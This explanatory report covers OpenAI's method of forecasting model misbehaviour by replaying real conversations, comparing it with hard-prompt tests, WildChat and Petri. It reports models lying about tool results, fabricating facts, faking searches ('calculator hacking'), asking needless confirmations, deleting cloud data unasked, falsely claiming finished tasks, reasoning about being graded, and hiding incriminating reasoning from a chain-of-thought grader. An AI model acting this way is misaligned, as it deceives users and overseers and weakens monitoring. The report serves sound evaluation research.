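3. Have an automated auditor search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
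4. Have a grader model label every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers with that label is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, one tenant's second message was "ok but im in texas, just write me the letter". The new model receives the tenant's first question, the old model's answer, and this second message, then writes the letter. The simulation stops there because the tenant's next message responded to the old model's letter. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

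The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, people who had opted out of model training, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

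A GPT-5 grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. Using the same grader before and after release is a good way to test the prompts, since a constant grading error affects both rates. But for the same reason, a close match between the rates doesn't show that either is correct.

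### Random messages against selected hard ones

OpenAI's usual safety test, called Challenging Prompts, also uses real messages, but only ones that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison is therefore between a random sample and a deliberately difficult one.

Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In each case, the rate could rise or fall. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of the 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was correct in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

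Three of the six wrong forecasts from the hard prompts were ties, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. The ties occurred because no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts about extremism, so the test could not detect a change. Without these three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation's success on extremism depended on very few examples. For GPT-5.1, it forecast a rise in unsafe answers from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, probably a difference of a case or two.

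The hard prompts are a much worse guide to how often a model fails. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of the prompts about harassment, but its rate in real use was 0.07%, about 400 times lower. To forecast real rates from these scores, the team had to fit a line through the results of three earlier models, separately for each kind of content. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and this method predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

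For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were better than the hard prompts' in six of nine categories.

### The previous model's rates as a forecast

A developer can also forecast without any test, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table compares this forecast with the simulation's for some of GPT-5.4's failures, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
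|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half.

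OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real failure rates across 60 forecasts for three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Real rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, and the same failures tend to be common in every model, so any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will correlate strongly with the results. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates across 20 categories is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

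The team's main test used a stricter score. If a forecast gives a failure the probability $p$, and the grader then finds it in $K$ of $N$ real answers, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

The simulation had the lower (better) loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). The average depends mostly on common failures. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but worse results on fabricated facts and calculator hacking offset that improvement.

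Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine categories. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer learns which rates changed only after the release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed. The simulation seems to provide real information about changes but add errors where little has changed.

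Williams and colleagues disclosed their corrections. They registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the software but before seeing the results. They later found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting this raised the p-value for the main comparison from 0.20 to 0.66. They also fixed a mistake that had weakened the hard prompts' estimates. The simulation's advantage over those estimates has a p-value of 0.047 in the final analysis, but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the fix after seeing the results.

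### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team's auditor found it in a simulation of that model's launch, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This was the only new kind of misconduct in the period and was fairly common, so finding it is limited evidence that the auditor would catch something subtler.

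For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the team ran a second simulation after the launch, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ answers messages from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ for the real rate. The error then has two parts:

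$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first part shows the effect of using messages from an older model's users. The second shows how much the simulation differs from the real service, for example because a search tool returns different results.

Most of the largest errors came from the second part. With a perfect copy of the real service, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that what people ask changed too little between these models to spoil the forecasts, which is encouraging for the use of recent user messages as test prompts. The team suspects the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

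OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, tries to avoid the problem by comparing two simulations. If the software misses a third of the cases for both models, the ratio between them is still right. Applying this method to GPT-5.4's figures improves the forecast for harassment. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But the method worsens the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

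Failure rates also vary from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using only the most recent messages.

### Simulating agents and their tools

Tool use is harder to test in agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex.

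At first, the result was easy to recognise. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task took the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could see:

- the original conversation, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- past tool calls and their responses
- read-only versions of network services.

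GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, so a different judge might detect more. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge a simulation of that same model, it judged the simulated version to be real 42% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was forecast to take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. This supports the method in agentic work, but the report doesn't give enough detail to judge how close the match was.

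OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misconduct that the grader missed.

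### Later forecasts and other developers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, OpenAI could reproduce GPT-5.5's real rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct. These figures come from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations after its release, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

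OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much since making them. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the main case in which the team committed to its ChatGPT forecasts before seeing the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad answers on mental health. Comparing these predictions with real rates later would be a valuable second test.

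No other developer appears to have published such a comparison. The nearest practice is at Anthropic. According to thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company had its own staff pilot-test that model and used test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. Both methods may make a test more realistic, but neither compares a predicted failure rate with the rate after release.

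### Whether a model can tell the simulation from real use

Williams and colleagues also tested whether simulated conversations look like tests to a model. GPT-5.2 produced the answers in every condition, and a separate copy classified each full conversation as real use or an evaluation. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

| Source | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming |
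|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Most of the 5.38% of real conversations that looked like tests came from people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. A similar share of simulated conversations looked like tests, which is unsurprising because everything before the last answer is real. The similarity does show that the replay added no obvious clues that a conversation was a test.

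The traditional tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions and requests to save code in a file called solution.py. The tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming, but no ordinary chat prompts written by a person or model to resemble users' messages. The 98.9% to 100% figure is therefore not an estimate for well-made synthetic chat prompts. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, but in the cheating and scheming scenarios the monitor often judged that metagaming had influenced the model's decisions.

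### WildChat in place of private conversations

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's recent traffic, so the team repeated the experiment with 100,000 random WildChat conversations to find out what an outsider could achieve. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to every conversation, and the team compared the failure rates with those from ChatGPT.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the average error would be about 24 or 4 using WildChat, and about 18 or 6 using the private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

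That is a good result for conversations from 2023 and 2024, most of them short. Sheahan and Carroll give an example of old conversations revealing a new fault. When given messages from WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although the older models in the original conversations did not have this fault.

The paper's companion post reports larger errors. For the misconduct categories, the average error was a factor of 3.6, compared with 2.5 in the paper. The post attributes the differences to its wider set of models, which adds GPT-5 and OpenAI's older o3 to the paper's three. The lists of failures also differ slightly, and only the post includes biological risks, for example. Neither figure is therefore a correction of the other, and an auditor testing a new kind of model should probably expect errors closer to the higher one.

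Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misconduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. Forecast accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the chain of thought expressed doubt.

WildChat is a much poorer guide to failures in agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to continue in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This can't be the typical difference, because they also found that 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference. They still matter, because a tester can't know in advance which forecasts will be that far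 off.

All these comparisons use OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. It is unknown whether WildChat predicts failures equally well for Claude or Gemini. Anthropic or Google could find out by replaying WildChat with one of their models and comparing the failure rates with those in their own traffic, without releasing any private conversations.

### The same order from WildChat and from Petri

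Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies by sending them 10,000 prompts from WildChat. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of faults to look for. They had no rates from deployed use to check the results against.

Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, which uses synthetic conversations to look for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and 53 of 55 pairs in the same order.

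The agreement is surprising because judges can easily tell Petri's conversations from real ones, while WildChat consists largely of brief everyday exchanges. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary answers may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in serious situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgment about what to refuse, even though its designers were looking for rarer ones. In that case, neither ranking would provide much evidence about serious failures.

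The models' ages may also partly explain the agreement, since newer models generally do better under both methods. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test. A researcher could separate the two main explanations by splitting Petri's score into common and serious faults and checking whether WildChat still predicts the serious ones.

An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and found almost the same order, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this check can't rule out a preference that the company's models share. A judge from another developer would provide better evidence.

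Either source may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model behaves better overall. But the comparison doesn't show that synthetic conversations can predict failure rates, because Petri, like the shopping-assistant test PQR, is designed to find failures.

### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample can only reveal failures that happen often enough to be in it. If a failure has a true rate $r$ and the tester replays $n$ independent conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case is

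$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

With a rate of 0.003% and 100,000 conversations, the expected number of cases is three, and the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

A single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One case in 100,000 gives an estimate of 0.001%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00003% to 0.0056%. If the tester sees no cases in 100,000, the true rate is probably below 0.003%, but it could still be above zero.

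Grading errors matter more when failures are this rare. Suppose three in every 100,000 answers contain a certain failure, and the grader finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless answers. It will then report about 13 cases instead of three. The grader would make the same mistake after the release, so the forecast would look accurate even though both counts were too high.

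OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a severe failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million conversations gives about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million.

Sampling more heavily from risky conversations can help measure rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations, always within the 0.1% in which someone asks for help with threatening another person. Within that group the rate is one in 1,000, so replaying 10,000 of these conversations should produce about ten cases. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.1% then gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of their method. The approach requires knowing which kinds of conversation are risky and how common they are, which a developer can measure in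 its own logs but an outsider can only guess.

This approach also misses failures that only become possible when a model gains a new ability. If a model can now send payments, old conversations won't show what it does when a tenant asks it to take back the deposit from the landlord's account, so someone has to write a prompt to test that.
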